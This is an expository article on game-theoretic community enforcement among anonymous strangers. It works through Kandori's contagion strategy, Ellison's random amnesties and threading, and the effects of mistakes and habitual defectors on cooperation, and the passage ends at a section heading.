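# Community Enforcement Among Strangers: Cooperation Under Anonymous Random Matching

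## The game strangers play and why ordinary retaliation fails

In community enforcement, people other than the victim punish a cheat. For example, when a trader swindles one customer, other customers stay away. Economists and game theorists study community enforcement to explain how large groups cooperate when any two members seldom deal with each other twice and courts are unlikely to step in. On eBay, a buyer and a seller may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, and Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the legal system gets involved only in the most egregious cases of cheating there.

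Economists came to the question through trade. Specialisation makes people richer, but it requires them to deal with people outside their own circle. In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer argue that the gains in wealth of the last thousand years would have been impossible without arrangements that support this impersonal exchange. Courts are one such arrangement, but much trade has happened without them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite the medieval Maghribi merchants and their overseas agents, and the ranchers and landowners of twentieth-century Shasta County, California, who had their own norms of behaviour and compensation.

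The formal model goes back to Rosenthal's *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents* (1979). Its players face a series of games in which both the game and the opponent can change. Each player forecasts an opponent's move using fixed probabilities that depend on the current situation but not on the longer past. Rosenthal looked for conditions under which these forecasts are right on average and each player's moves are the best response to them. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) used the same kind of setting to study enforcement. Existing theory explained cooperation between fixed partners, but Kandori was interested in the many important transactions that are infrequent because people gain more from dealing with a range of specialists than from sticking to one partner.

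### The game and the matching

In each meeting, two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Flood and Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name to make their idea easier for an audience of psychologists. The table gives a player's own payoff.

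| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Player defects** | 1+g | 0 |

Here g is the extra profit from cheating a cooperative partner, and ℓ is the loss that partner suffers. Both are positive, and theorists usually also assume that g is less than 1+ℓ, so that two partners do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns cheating each other.

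Suppose two people agree to swap goods by post. A sound parcel costs its sender 1 and is worth 2 to its recipient, while a box of bricks costs nothing and is worth nothing. If both send sound parcels, each gains 1. If only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gains 2, so in this example g = 1 and ℓ = 1. If both send bricks, neither gains anything. Sending bricks therefore earns 1 more than sending a sound parcel whatever the other person does, so predicting their choice does not help. For general payoffs, if the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns pg + (1−p)ℓ more than cooperating, which is positive for every p.

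Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single meeting. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. For example, when everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the parcel game, both would prefer mutual cooperation, but neither has a reason to cooperate.

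The population version has an even number N of players. Each period, the players are randomly paired, with every pairing equally likely and independent of earlier ones, and each pair plays the game once. Matching is anonymous, meaning that players don't know whom they face. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives journal refereeing as an everyday example. A player learns what the current partner did only after both have moved, and learns nothing about other matches. After ten periods, a player knows only the moves made in their own ten matches, without knowing who the partners were. Deb and González-Díaz (2010), in *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, interpret the set-up as a large market of strangers who may trade in good faith or cheat.

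### Two players who keep meeting

If the same two people played each other repeatedly, instead of meeting others in the population, their choices would depend on how much the future counts. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period relative to this one. It can represent patience, so that at δ = 0.99 a payoff tomorrow counts for 99% of the same payoff today. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next period, as with a market stall that has a 1% chance of closing each day. The calculation is the same under either reading, and where both apply, δ is the product of the two factors. A payoff of 1 in this period and every later one is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), or 100 when δ = 0.99.

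Let both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Keeping to the rule is worth 1/(1−δ). A player who cheats today collects 1+g and then nothing, since the partner will never cooperate again. Cooperation therefore pays when

1/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 10 and cheating is worth 2. At δ = 0.4, honesty is worth only about 1.67 and cheating is still worth 2, so both players cheat. The players must also not know which round will be their last. If they did, both would cheat in that round, so neither would have a reason to be honest in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

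Nash equilibrium doesn't require a threat like this to be worth carrying out. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to sue anyone who steals a chocolate bar, and nobody steals. This is a Nash equilibrium even if a lawsuit would cost the shopkeeper far more than the bar, because the shopkeeper never has to sue. Sequential equilibrium requires every player's strategy to be worth carrying out at every point, including points that should never arise, given reasonable beliefs about what has happened out of sight. "Reasonable" here means that a player who sees an unexpected move must treat it as a rare slip, independent of anyone else's slips, and cannot simply assume that everyone has slipped at once.

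Permanent retaliation between two players easily passes this test because, once one has defected, each expects the other to defect from then on, and defecting is the best reply. The test is much harder to pass in a large anonymous population, because a player who encounters a defection has to guess how many others have encountered one.

The result for pairs is an example of a folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any payoffs that leave each player better off than the worst the others could force on them. Two flatmates who expect to share a kitchen for years may wash up on alternate days, or one may do two thirds of the washing up, and either arrangement can last if the alternative is a permanently filthy sink. Wolitzky treats as the benchmark Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version, which covers any number of players, provided each sees everything the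 others do.

### Strangers who rarely meet again

Return to the N players and, for now, let them recognise one another. Each could keep a private account with every other player and apply the two-player rule inside it: cooperate with this person until one of the two defects in a shared match, then never cooperate with that person again. Cheating a partner still brings in g at once. The loss, however, falls only in those later periods when chance brings the same two together, and that happens with probability 1/(N−1) in each period. Retaliation within the pair deters cheating only when

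g ≤ δ / [(1−δ)(N−1)].

When N = 2, this is the condition for a fixed pair. When g = 1, it simplifies to (1−δ)N ≤ 1, so the discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/N. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, use the same account-by-account argument but allow for the possibility that some partners never cooperate.

In a hamlet of 20 people with δ = 0.99 and g = 1, (1−δ)N is 0.2. Someone who cheats a partner gains 1 but forfeits future dealings with that partner worth 0.99/(0.01 × 19), or about 5.2, so cooperation holds. In a town of 1,000 equally patient people, (1−δ)N rises to 10 and the forfeited dealings are worth only about 0.1, far less than the gain from cheating. Preventing cheating there would require a discount factor of 0.999.

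Cheating one partner spoils only that relationship, so a townsman who cheats all 999 of his partners collects 999 separate gains, each followed by its own small loss. Having many partners therefore does not help deter cheating, because the loss in each relationship must by itself offset the gain from cheating in it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky make the same point by considering how much the next meeting counts. Two people who meet on average once every N−1 periods effectively have a discount factor of about δ^(N−1), or roughly 0.00004 in the town. This figure assumes evenly spaced meetings. Random meetings sometimes come early, which raises the effective factor to about 0.09, still below the 0.5 that a fixed pair with g = 1 needs to sustain cooperation.

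In calendar time, (1−δ)N is roughly the rate at which people discount the future divided by the rate at which a given pair meets, as Wolitzky derives in a footnote. Suppose people have one encounter a day and discount the future by 5% a year. In a town of 1,000, a given pair meets about every 2.7 years, (1−δ)N is about 0.14, and bilateral retaliation would work. The threshold for g = 1 is about 7,300 people, where a pair meets once in twenty years. This assumes that a victim still recognizes a face after two decades and that nobody dies or moves away in the meantime. If the relationship has a 10% yearly chance of ending for such reasons, the threshold falls to about 2,400. In a city of a million, a given pair meets on average once in about 2,700 years, which is too rare for bilateral retaliation to work at any plausible degree of patience.

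For any fixed N, bilateral retaliation can sustain cooperation if δ is close enough to 1. Wolitzky therefore argues that theorists who care about large societies should let N and δ grow together instead of holding N fixed while δ approaches 1. The relevant case for trade among strangers has δ close to 1 and (1−δ)N large. People trade often and care about their future dealings, but they rarely deal with the same person again.

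Anonymity rules out targeted retaliation even when the two players meet again, however soon that happens and however patient both are, because the victim cannot recognise the cheat. The victim can only forgive or punish the next partner, who is almost certainly innocent.

People seem to behave differently when others can tell who they are. Wolitzky describes an experiment that Habyarimana and colleagues ran in Kampala, Uganda, using the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. When recipients could not see who was giving, givers treated members of their own ethnic group and outsiders alike. When recipients could see, givers were substantially more generous to their own group. If affection for fellow members drove the giving, the same favoritism should have appeared when givers were hidden, so the researchers attributed the difference to fear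 of punishment within the group. This inference is open to question because the recipient in this game cannot punish anybody. It assumes that givers respond to being seen as they would outside the laboratory, where being seen can have consequences. The same researchers found a similar pattern in a prisoner's dilemma where a third party could punish.

### What has to reach third parties

In a community where everyone sees every match and defects forever after a single defection anywhere, a cheat gains g once and then loses 1 in every later period, because each new partner defects. The condition for cooperation is again δ ≥ g/(1+g), which does not depend on N. With g = 1, a million people could cooperate at δ = 0.5, whereas retaliation inside pairs would require δ = 0.999999. The only difference from the town is who finds out about a defection; the players, the payoffs and how often a cheat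 meets someone new are the same. On these assumptions, Wolitzky sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in bigger groups, but he finds it hard to imagine everyone observing everything in the settings he has in mind, such as village schools, loans between neighbours and online sales.

Real communities lie somewhere between these two extremes. Research on community enforcement examines what information must reach third parties so that cheating a stranger leaves the cheater worse off.

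Theorists have proposed half a dozen ways to sustain cooperation among strangers. The least demanding works without passing on information about anyone. Players who meet a defection start defecting against everyone, so the breakdown spreads and eventually reaches the person who began it. Kandori showed that this threat can sustain cooperation among anonymous players, as did Ellison's later *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). Kandori also considered labels, such as a membership or a licence, which a fixed rule updates according to the holder's behaviour. Records show a new partner what someone has done before. Gossip spreads similar news by word of mouth, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that letting partners talk before they play can restore cooperation even if a few people always cheat. Money can partly replace a record, since the person holding it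 has usually given something to somebody to get it. And where lives are limited and generations overlap, the young can reward or punish their elders for how they treated people who have since gone.

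## Kandori's contagion strategy: how one defection spreads

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori uses the spread of defection, the first of these mechanisms, as an example of how a community can cooperate even when its members know only their own experience.

Everyone begins by cooperating, and a player who has seen only mutual cooperation continues to cooperate. After a match in which either player defects, both defect against every later partner. At any moment, each player is either a cooperator, who has never committed or met a defection, or a defector, who has. Players cannot tell which type a partner is until the partner has moved.

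Suppose a trader in a large market cheats a customer. In the next period both are defectors, and they almost certainly meet two cooperators, who become defectors too, so the number of defectors grows to four, then eight. Because the customer cannot single out the trader, the trader is punished only as defection spreads through the rest of the market. The trader earns 1+g from each new cooperator until none remain, after which every match yields 0 instead of the 1 that honesty would have earned.

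The threat of contagion sustains cooperation in a Nash equilibrium if no player wants to defect first. For a sequential equilibrium, a player who has just met a defection must also want to start defecting, and this condition is harder to satisfy.

### Four players, worked through

With four players, we can follow every path by hand. Suppose Ann cheats Bob while Cat and Dan cooperate with each other. Ann earns 1+g. In the next period, Ann and Bob both defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other and earn 0, and the same situation recurs a period later. With probability 2/3 Ann meets Cat or Dan, and Bob meets the other one. Ann then earns 1+g again, and from the following period on, all four defect and earn 0.

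Let V be the value to Ann of the situation with two defectors. Then V = (2/3)(1+g) + (1/3)δV, which gives V = 2(1+g)/(3−δ). Cheating Bob is therefore worth (1+g) + δV in all, or (1+g)(3+δ)/(3−δ). Honesty is worth 1/(1−δ), so Ann stays honest if

1/(1−δ) ≥ (1+g)(3+δ)/(3−δ).

With g = 1 this becomes 2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least about 0.69. Cooperation in a fixed pair requires a δ of only 0.5, because the victim immediately retaliates against the cheater. If the four players recognised one another and retaliated only within each pair, they would need a δ of 0.75, so even in a group this small, punishing strangers deters cheating better than punishing only the cheater.

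Bob must treat Ann's move as a lone slip, so he believes that she is the only other defector. (If he could believe that everyone had defected at once, he would defect too, and weaker versions of equilibrium allow him that belief, as Wolitzky notes.) Bob can defect from now on, as the strategy prescribes, or cooperate once more and defect afterwards. It is enough to check this single departure, because if no single departure benefits him, no series of departures does either.

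Suppose g = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If Bob meets Cat, he gets 0.1 more that period by cheating her than by cooperating. But if he cooperates, Cat remains a cooperator for another period, while Ann turns Dan into a defector. Bob then has a 1/3 chance of meeting Cat again and cheating her for 1.1, which is worth 0.9 × 1.1/3 = 0.33 today. Cooperating with her now is therefore worth 0.23 more than cheating her, because it leaves Bob a cooperator to cheat later. The same holds if he meets Dan.

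Against this stands the chance of meeting Ann again, in which case cooperating costs him ℓ. Bob meets Cat or Dan with probability 2/3 and Ann with probability 1/3, so he joins in only if ℓ is at least 2 × 0.23 = 0.46. For general payoffs the condition is

ℓ ≥ (2/3)δ(1+g) − 2g.

If three players are already defectors, the required ℓ is a quarter as large, because there is less spread left to slow. The strategy is therefore hardest to sustain when Bob believes Ann acted alone.

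Patience gives Ann a reason to cooperate, but it also makes Bob reluctant to punish, because the benefit of holding back comes later. *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games* (Camera and Gioffrè, 2022) describes the two conditions as a floor and a ceiling on δ. With four players, g = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.3, the floor is about 0.21 and the ceiling about 0.68. At δ = 0.9 contagion is still a Nash equilibrium, but Bob would not carry out the threat to punish.

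The threat to spread defection is more believable when the temptation to cheat, g, is larger. With four players and g of 0.5 or more, the right-hand side of Bob's condition is never positive, so he defects too, however small ℓ is. He then gains enough from cheating today's partner that he has no reason to cooperate now to keep others cooperating later.

Kandori overcomes Bob's reluctance to defect by assuming a large ℓ. As Pei states the theorem, for every g and every population size there are thresholds for ℓ and δ above which the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium. When ℓ is large, the risk of cooperating with a partner who may defect outweighs the benefit of slowing the spread.

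### How fast defection spreads

In a large population, if a share y is still cooperating, roughly y² will be cooperating one period later, because a cooperator keeps cooperating only after meeting another cooperator. While defectors are rare, their number roughly doubles each period. Growth slows when defectors begin to meet mostly one another, so the spread is close to an S-shaped logistic curve.

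For the town of 1,000, after one person cheats, the approximation gives:

| Periods since the first defection | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 16 | 62 | 226 | 641 | 983 |

In a city of a million, defection takes only about ten periods longer to spread, because a thousandfold increase in population is about ten doublings. If people have one encounter a day, a single swindle spreads defection through the town in under two weeks and through the city in little more than three.

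This explains the condition on patience. A cheat can expect to meet only about log₂N cooperators before nearly everyone defects, so cheating is worth at most about (1+g) log₂N. Honesty is worth 1/(1−δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if (1−δ) log₂N is below 1/(1+g). Wolitzky puts the result as a limit: contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium whenever (1−δ) log N tends to 0. Retaliation within pairs needs (1−δ)N to be small, which is far more demanding. With g = 1, the lowest discount factors that deter cheating are:

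| Players | Contagion | Retaliation within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 0.999999 |

In the town with δ = 0.99, where retaliation within pairs failed, cheating is worth about 18 under the contagion strategy, compared with 100 for honesty. The strategy does not require people to recognise each other.

Larger populations still require more patient players. For a fixed δ, cheating always becomes profitable in a large enough population, because defection spreads too slowly to deter it. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, the limit is roughly 130 people.

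### Exact bounds for any group size

Kandori tracked the spread with a table of the probabilities of moving from any number of defectors to any other. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, reduce what matters in that table to one number, the contact rate. When k players are defectors, the contact rate φₖ is the share of a defector's present and future matches, weighted by δ, in which the partner is a cooperator. A defector's expected payoff is then φₖ(1+g)/(1−δ).

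Someone who starts a spread is the only defector at first, so starting one doesn't pay if

φ₁ ≤ 1/(1+g).

The contact rate φ₁ falls as δ rises, so each g and N has one exact lowest δ that sustains cooperation, and this threshold increases with both g and N. For four players, φ₁ = (1−δ)(3+δ)/(3−δ), which reproduces Ann's condition. When g = 0.1, the lowest δ is 0.48 for 20 players, 0.21 for four players and 0.09 for a fixed pair.

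Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, give an intermediate case. With 12 players and δ = 0.9, they find that a player who starts the contagion meets cooperators in about 29.5% of matches, weighted the same way. With the payoffs used here, this means contagion deters cheating for any g up to about 2.4.

Camera and Gioffré also give the exact ℓ at which a victim is willing to join in. Let σₖ = (N−k)/(N−1) be the chance that a defector meets a cooperator in the current period. Let Sₖ be the number of extra cooperators, discounted from the next period, that a defector can expect to meet later by cooperating once now. Then the condition is

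ℓ ≥ [δ(1+g)Sₖ − σₖg] / (1−σₖ).

The term with Sₖ is the gain from slowing the spread, σₖg is the profit given up by not cheating today, and 1−σₖ is the chance of meeting another defector and losing ℓ. With N = 4 and k = 2, σ₂ is 2/3 and S₂ is 2/9, and the formula reduces to Bob's condition. The required ℓ never falls as δ rises. It shrinks as k grows, so the case to check is always a victim who believes that only the cheat has defected.

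From this they derive a simple guarantee: if ℓ is at least N−2, a victim will punish at any δ and under any belief about the number of defectors. The reasoning is short. Sparing a cooperator can never bring the victim more than one extra cooperator to cheat later, worth 1+g. It costs g today. The net benefit is therefore at most 1, and it arises only when the partner is a cooperator, which for k = 2 is N−2 times as likely as meeting the cheat again. An ℓ of N−2 makes up for those odds. (If mutual cooperation pays c and mutual defection d, the figure becomes (N−2)(c−d).)

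An ℓ of N−2 is more than necessary. For four players N−2 is 2, while Bob needed only 0.46. But the required ℓ can grow in proportion to the population, and Pei objects that it becomes implausibly large. In the town of 1,000, ℓ matters only if the victim meets the cheat in the next match, which has a chance of one in 999. The advantage of waiting, by contrast, is nearly certain. If the victim cooperates once, the spread continues from three defectors instead of four, which delays it by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 of a period. In effect the victim gains about 0.4 of an extra cooperator. With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, ℓ would have to be around 320, so a victim would lose as much from being cheated once as 320 honest deals bring in, which doesn't happen in ordinary trade between strangers.

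Pei's objection does not hold once g passes about 0.7. The gain from cheating today's partner then exceeds anything the delay can bring, even for very patient players in a large population, so victims punish whatever ℓ is. The parcel swap, where g = 1, is well above this threshold. The problem arises only when cheating is slightly more profitable than honesty, but many everyday dealings are of that sort.

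Two changes to the model make both decisions easier. Camera and Gioffré let each player see the moves of some people outside the match, without learning who they are. Defection then spreads faster, so a player gains less by starting it, and one person who keeps cooperating does less to slow it. Duffy and Xie keep 12 players but let them play in larger groups, so a single defection leads several people to defect at once. If players are patient enough, cooperation becomes steadily easier to sustain as the groups grow, and is easiest when the whole population plays together.

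### Regulars and passers-by

Kandori's players meet everyone equally often, whereas most people have regular contacts and also deal with strangers they will never see again. Harrington (1995), in *Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled the second case. His players meet at random, but each routinely deals with only some of the others and knows very little about what anyone has done before. He showed that it can be optimal for a player to follow the same rule of thumb with regular contacts and with people the player never expects to meet again. The rule produces cooperation in every encounter, so a stranger passing through may be treated honestly even though the two will have no later dealings to enforce it. Wolitzky groups this result with Kandori's as an early proof that collective punishment can sustain cooperation.

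### One mistake is enough

Under the contagion strategy, a player who has become a defector never cooperates again, and once everyone defects, a player who tries cooperating loses ℓ. This severity deters Ann from defecting. But the players cannot distinguish a swindle from an accident, so a parcel lost in the post sets off the same collapse as a box of bricks.

Mistakes are more frequent in larger populations. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 people defects by mistake once in 10,000 matches. On average, the first mistake comes after about ten periods, and a dozen periods later 98% of the town is defecting. If people meet once a day, cooperation would typically last less than a month. In a town ten times larger, someone would defect by mistake about once a day.

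Wolitzky notes that the political scientists Fearon and Laitin began from this fragility when they asked why some quarrels between members of different ethnic groups set off a spiral of retaliation, while others stay contained because each group disciplines its own members.

Kandori's equilibrium describes a community in which nobody ever defects, even by mistake. Ellison later softened the punishment so that cooperation can resume. This change also makes victims willing to punish when ℓ is small.

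## Ellison's repairs: random amnesties and interleaved games

Kandori's strategy has two weaknesses. Victims may refuse to punish unless ℓ is very large, and a single mistake ends cooperation for good. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Kandori's suggestion that this fragility may be the main reason why such norms are rare. Ellison traced both weaknesses to the severity of the punishment. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* he made the punishment milder and showed that patient players can then cooperate for every g, ℓ and population size.

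### An amnesty that everyone sees

Suppose everybody sees the same random number between 0 and 1 at the end of each period. If the number is below a cut-off q, those who have committed or met a defection defect in the next period, as under Kandori's strategy. If it is above q, everyone goes back to cooperating, whatever they have done or seen. Traders could, for example, agree to forgive all past defections whenever it rains on market day.

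Punishment continues from one period to the next with probability q. Kandori's strategy is the case q = 1, and at q = 0 nobody ever punishes. A higher q makes people less willing to defect first, because they would suffer from the resulting spread of defection for longer. It also makes victims less willing to punish, because slowing a longer-lasting spread is worth more to them. Ellison had to show that some q is high enough to deter people from defecting first and low enough that victims still punish.

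In the four-player example with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, Bob would punish under permanent punishment only if ℓ was at least 0.46. Ann gains 0.1 by cheating Bob. With probability 1−q, an amnesty follows at once and she loses nothing. With probability q, the next period opens with Ann and Bob as defectors. H is the amount Ann then expects to lose before the next amnesty, compared with everyone cooperating.

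In that period she expects to earn 2/3 × 1.1, or 0.733, instead of 1. Losses one period further on count only if the punishment continues, so they have weight δq, or x for short. With probability 1/3 Ann meets Bob and nothing changes. With probability 2/3 all four players become defectors, and she loses 1 in every period until the amnesty. So

H = 0.267 + x[(1/3)H + (2/3)/(1−x)].

Ann stays honest if xH ≥ 0.1, which simplifies to 1.1x² + 1.2x − 0.3 ≥ 0 and holds when x is at least about 0.21. At δ = 0.9, she is therefore just indifferent when q is about 0.23. The threat is light, since she would go unpunished more than three times out of four, but the temptation to cheat is also small.

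Suppose Ann has cheated, no amnesty has come, and Bob meets Cat. Cheating Cat earns him 0.1 more than cooperating. If he cooperates, Ann still turns Dan into a defector, so Bob benefits only if the punishment continues and he meets Cat again in the next period. The expected benefit is 0.21 × 1.1/3, or 0.077, compared with 0.33 under permanent punishment. Bob therefore prefers to cheat Cat. If he meets Ann instead, cooperating would lower his payoff by ℓ without slowing the spread of defection, so he punishes her for any positive ℓ.

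### Why every victim joins in

The example works because one more defector does less harm when there are already many. With x = 0.21, Ann's expected earnings before the next amnesty are:

| Defectors, including Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's earnings | 1.265 | 0.788 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Loss if there were one more defector | 0.477 | 0.422 | 0.367 | – |

When Ann cheats Bob, he becomes the second defector, and she loses 0.477 from the next period. By the time Bob can cheat Cat, Ann is already turning Dan into a defector, so Cat would be the fourth and Bob would lose only 0.367. Weighted by 0.21, the two losses are 0.100 and 0.077. Each of them gains 0.1 by cheating, so Ann is indifferent between cheating and cooperating, while Bob prefers to cheat.

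Pei (2023), in *Community Enforcement*, sets out the general proof, which fixes every future pairing in advance. Suppose Cat becomes a defector today. This lowers Ann's payoff by 1+g in some later period only if Ann's partner in that period caught defection solely through a chain that began with Cat. With more defectors at the outset, the other chains reach more people, so fewer people defect because of Cat alone, and the harm to Ann can shrink but not grow. Since this holds for every possible sequence of pairings, it also holds on average, and the victim need not know how many defectors there are.

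Let q be the value at which a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The gain g from defecting then equals the harm to that player from creating one defector when there are no others. A victim knows that there is at least one other defector, so creating a new one harms the victim by less than g. Defecting is therefore better against a cooperator, and it is also better against a defector because it avoids the loss ℓ.

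Such a q exists because the harm depends on δ and q only through their product. A loss t periods ahead is discounted by δᵗ and occurs only if t draws in a row bring no amnesty, which has probability qᵗ, so its combined weight is (δq)ᵗ. Let δ* be the lowest discount factor at which permanent contagion deters a first defection. If δ > δ*, setting q = δ*/δ makes the product equal δ* and restores the indifference.

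Ellison's strategy thus requires no more patience than Kandori's needs to be a Nash equilibrium. With g = 1, the discount factor thresholds are still 0.69 for four players and 0.93 for 1,000, but the strategy is now a sequential equilibrium for every positive ℓ.

Amnesties help most where victims were least willing to carry out permanent punishments. In the town of 1,000 with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, they would do so only if ℓ was at least about 320. Contagion in this town deters a first defection once δ reaches about 0.77, so a q of about 0.78 is enough, and victims then punish for any positive ℓ. A punishment lasts three or four periods on average, by which time defection has usually reached only a handful of people. Deterrence comes mostly from the rare long punishments. About one swindle in twelve goes ten periods without an amnesty, and by then most of the town is defecting.

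Amnesties can also come too often. As Camera and Gioffré point out, the prospect of a return to cooperation raises the payoff from cheating. For a given q, honesty requires a δ of at least δ*/q. If δ is 0.8 and δ* is 0.77, an amnesty can therefore follow at most about one period in 27.

### Players who differ in patience

Setting q = δ*/δ assumes that all players have the same δ. Ellison showed that a single q can also work for players with different δ, as long as all of them are patient enough. The harm from one more defector strictly decreases as the number of defectors grows, so there is a range of values of δq at which honest players strictly prefer to cooperate and victims strictly prefer to punish.

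For the four players with g = 0.1, this range runs from 0.21 to 0.27 however small ℓ is, and extends further if ℓ is larger. If the community sets q at 0.27, a player with a δ of 0.78 has a δq of 0.21, and a player with a δ close to 1 has a δq just under 0.27. Everyone in between also falls inside the range. The others' behaviour depends on q and on whom they meet, not on their patience, so each player needs to consider only his own δ.

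### Splitting time into separate games

The random number shortens the punishment and is the signal for everyone to resume cooperation at the same moment. The timing matters because players only slightly prefer cooperating even when everyone else cooperates. A player who suspected that one other person was still defecting would be in Bob's position, and would defect too.

Ellison also found a way to do without the public number. Permanent contagion is already a sequential equilibrium for players whose δ lies in the narrow range just described. With four players and g = 0.1, for example, players with a δ of 0.25 both cooperate and punish, for any positive ℓ. Players with a δ of 0.9 care too much about the future to punish, so Ellison lengthens the wait between rounds of each game, which makes them give its future less weight.

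The players divide the periods among several separate games, which they play in turn. With 13 games, the first takes place in periods 1, 14, 27 and so on, the second in periods 2, 15, 28 and so on. A player who meets a defection in period 5 defects in periods 18, 31, 44 and every thirteenth period after that, but keeps cooperating in all the others. The next round of any game is 13 periods away, so its weight is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25.

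Ann would still gain 0.1 by cheating in period 5, but her expected loss from the later rounds of that game is now 0.137. In period 18, Bob gains 0.1 by cheating Cat, while sparing her is worth only 0.093. Both therefore follow the strategy. Fourteen games would also work. With twelve, the weight is 0.28 and Bob would not punish if ℓ were very small. With fifteen, it is just under 0.21 and Ann would cheat. Linking the games doesn't help, because a defection in one doesn't affect play in another.

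A suitable number of games always exists if δ is close enough to 1, because successive powers of δ are then so close together that one must fall inside the range. For these four players, a δ above 0.77 is enough.

Wolitzky, who calls this technique threading, considers the realism of both devices debatable. With threading at δ = 0.999, the four players would have to keep track of at least 1,299 separate games. Threading also allows less variation in patience among players. With 13 games and a very small ℓ, every player's δ would have to lie between about 0.887 and 0.905, whereas one amnesty rule worked for all players with δ of 0.78 or higher.

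### What mistakes cost

Now suppose that every player defects by mistake with a small probability ε in each period, independently of the others and of earlier periods. Under random amnesties, cooperation returns with certainty after any mistake, and Ellison proved that the strategy remains an equilibrium when ε is small enough. The community must choose a q that makes both preferences strict, because even a slight risk of someone else's mistake could lead an indifferent player to cheat.

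For the four players at δ = 0.9, q = 0.25 is suitable. If each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 periods, someone makes one about every 250 periods. The resulting punishment lasts a third of a period on average, because an amnesty comes immediately three times out of four. The group therefore spends about one period in 750 punishing.

More patient players do not need longer punishments. As δ approaches 1, q falls towards a fixed number below 1, so the expected length of a punishment remains finite. The payoff loss from each mistake therefore stays bounded, and mistakes become rarer as ε falls. So for a given N, average payoffs are close to the full cooperative payoff of 1 when players are very patient and ε is close to 0.

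Threading gives a weaker guarantee. Punishment within each game is permanent, so all 13 games eventually break down for good. Payoffs are still close to 1 when mistakes are rare, because players discount the distant future. With mistakes once in 1,000 periods, a game lasts on average about 250 rounds, or some 3,250 periods, before someone errs. At δ = 0.9, players give almost no weight to payoffs that far away. After 10,000 periods, everyone would probably be defecting.

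Ellison's result also depends on the population staying fixed as mistakes become rarer. Wolitzky notes that it fails if N grows while the expected number of mistakes per period, Nε, stays constant. Larger populations need longer punishments because defection takes longer to spread. In a city of a million with g = 1, where δ* is about 0.965, a punishment has to last about 28 periods on average. If a mistake occurs somewhere about every ten periods, a punishment will be under way nearly three-quarters of the time, and this share rises as the city grows.

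If ε itself stays constant, the problem is worse. When each person defects by mistake once in 10,000 periods, a city of a million has about 100 mistakes per period. Someone who cheats adds less than 1% to the defection already spreading, and so loses almost nothing by it.

Greater patience can only partly make up for mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that with a fixed ε and no communication, players cannot cooperate if (1−δ)N^(1/4) is large, even if they recognise their partners. Without mistakes, contagion deters cheating if (1−δ) log N is small. The fourth root of N eventually grows much faster than its logarithm. For a population of 100 million, the fourth root is 100 and the logarithm is about 18. The result concerns rates of growth, so it gives no exact threshold for a particular town, but it implies that very large groups need considerably more patience to withstand mistakes. When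 mistakes are common, communities need better information, such as records of what a partner has done.

### One player who always defects

Ellison's argument covers players who occasionally make mistakes, but he described another problem as "more important practically and harder to overcome" than mistakes. If one player were "crazy" and defected in every period, he wrote, contagious strategies would not support cooperation. He added that assuming all players are rational and know one another's strategies is fairly implausible in large populations.

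Amnesties do not help here, because a habitual defector ignores them. Suppose the other three players know that Dan always defects. After an amnesty, Bob meets Cat while Ann meets Dan and becomes a defector again. Bob is now in the same position as after Ann cheated him, where sparing Cat is worth 0.077 and cheating her is worth 0.1. The smaller harm from cheating that makes him willing to punish also makes him unwilling to resume cooperation.

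In practice nobody would be told about Dan. Pei explains that each player's guess about the number of habitual defectors then depends on their own experience. When defections are independent mistakes, everyone can be nearly certain that an amnesty has restored cooperation. But when there may be habitual defectors, a player who has met defections soon after several amnesties has good reason to doubt this, and may stop cooperating while luckier players continue. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, later proved that no strategy can sustain cooperation in large anonymous populations with habitual defectors, however patient the other players are.

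## Folk theorems beyond the prisoner's dilemma, and why a few habitual defectors undo them

In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who starts defecting gains immediately, whatever the next partner does. Kandori's and Ellison's strategies both depend on this. In many other interactions, punishing a stranger for someone else's offence immediately costs the punisher money. A shopper who buys only cheap coats everywhere after one shop sold her a bad one mostly hurts herself, because most shops are honest.

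### A market where punishing is expensive

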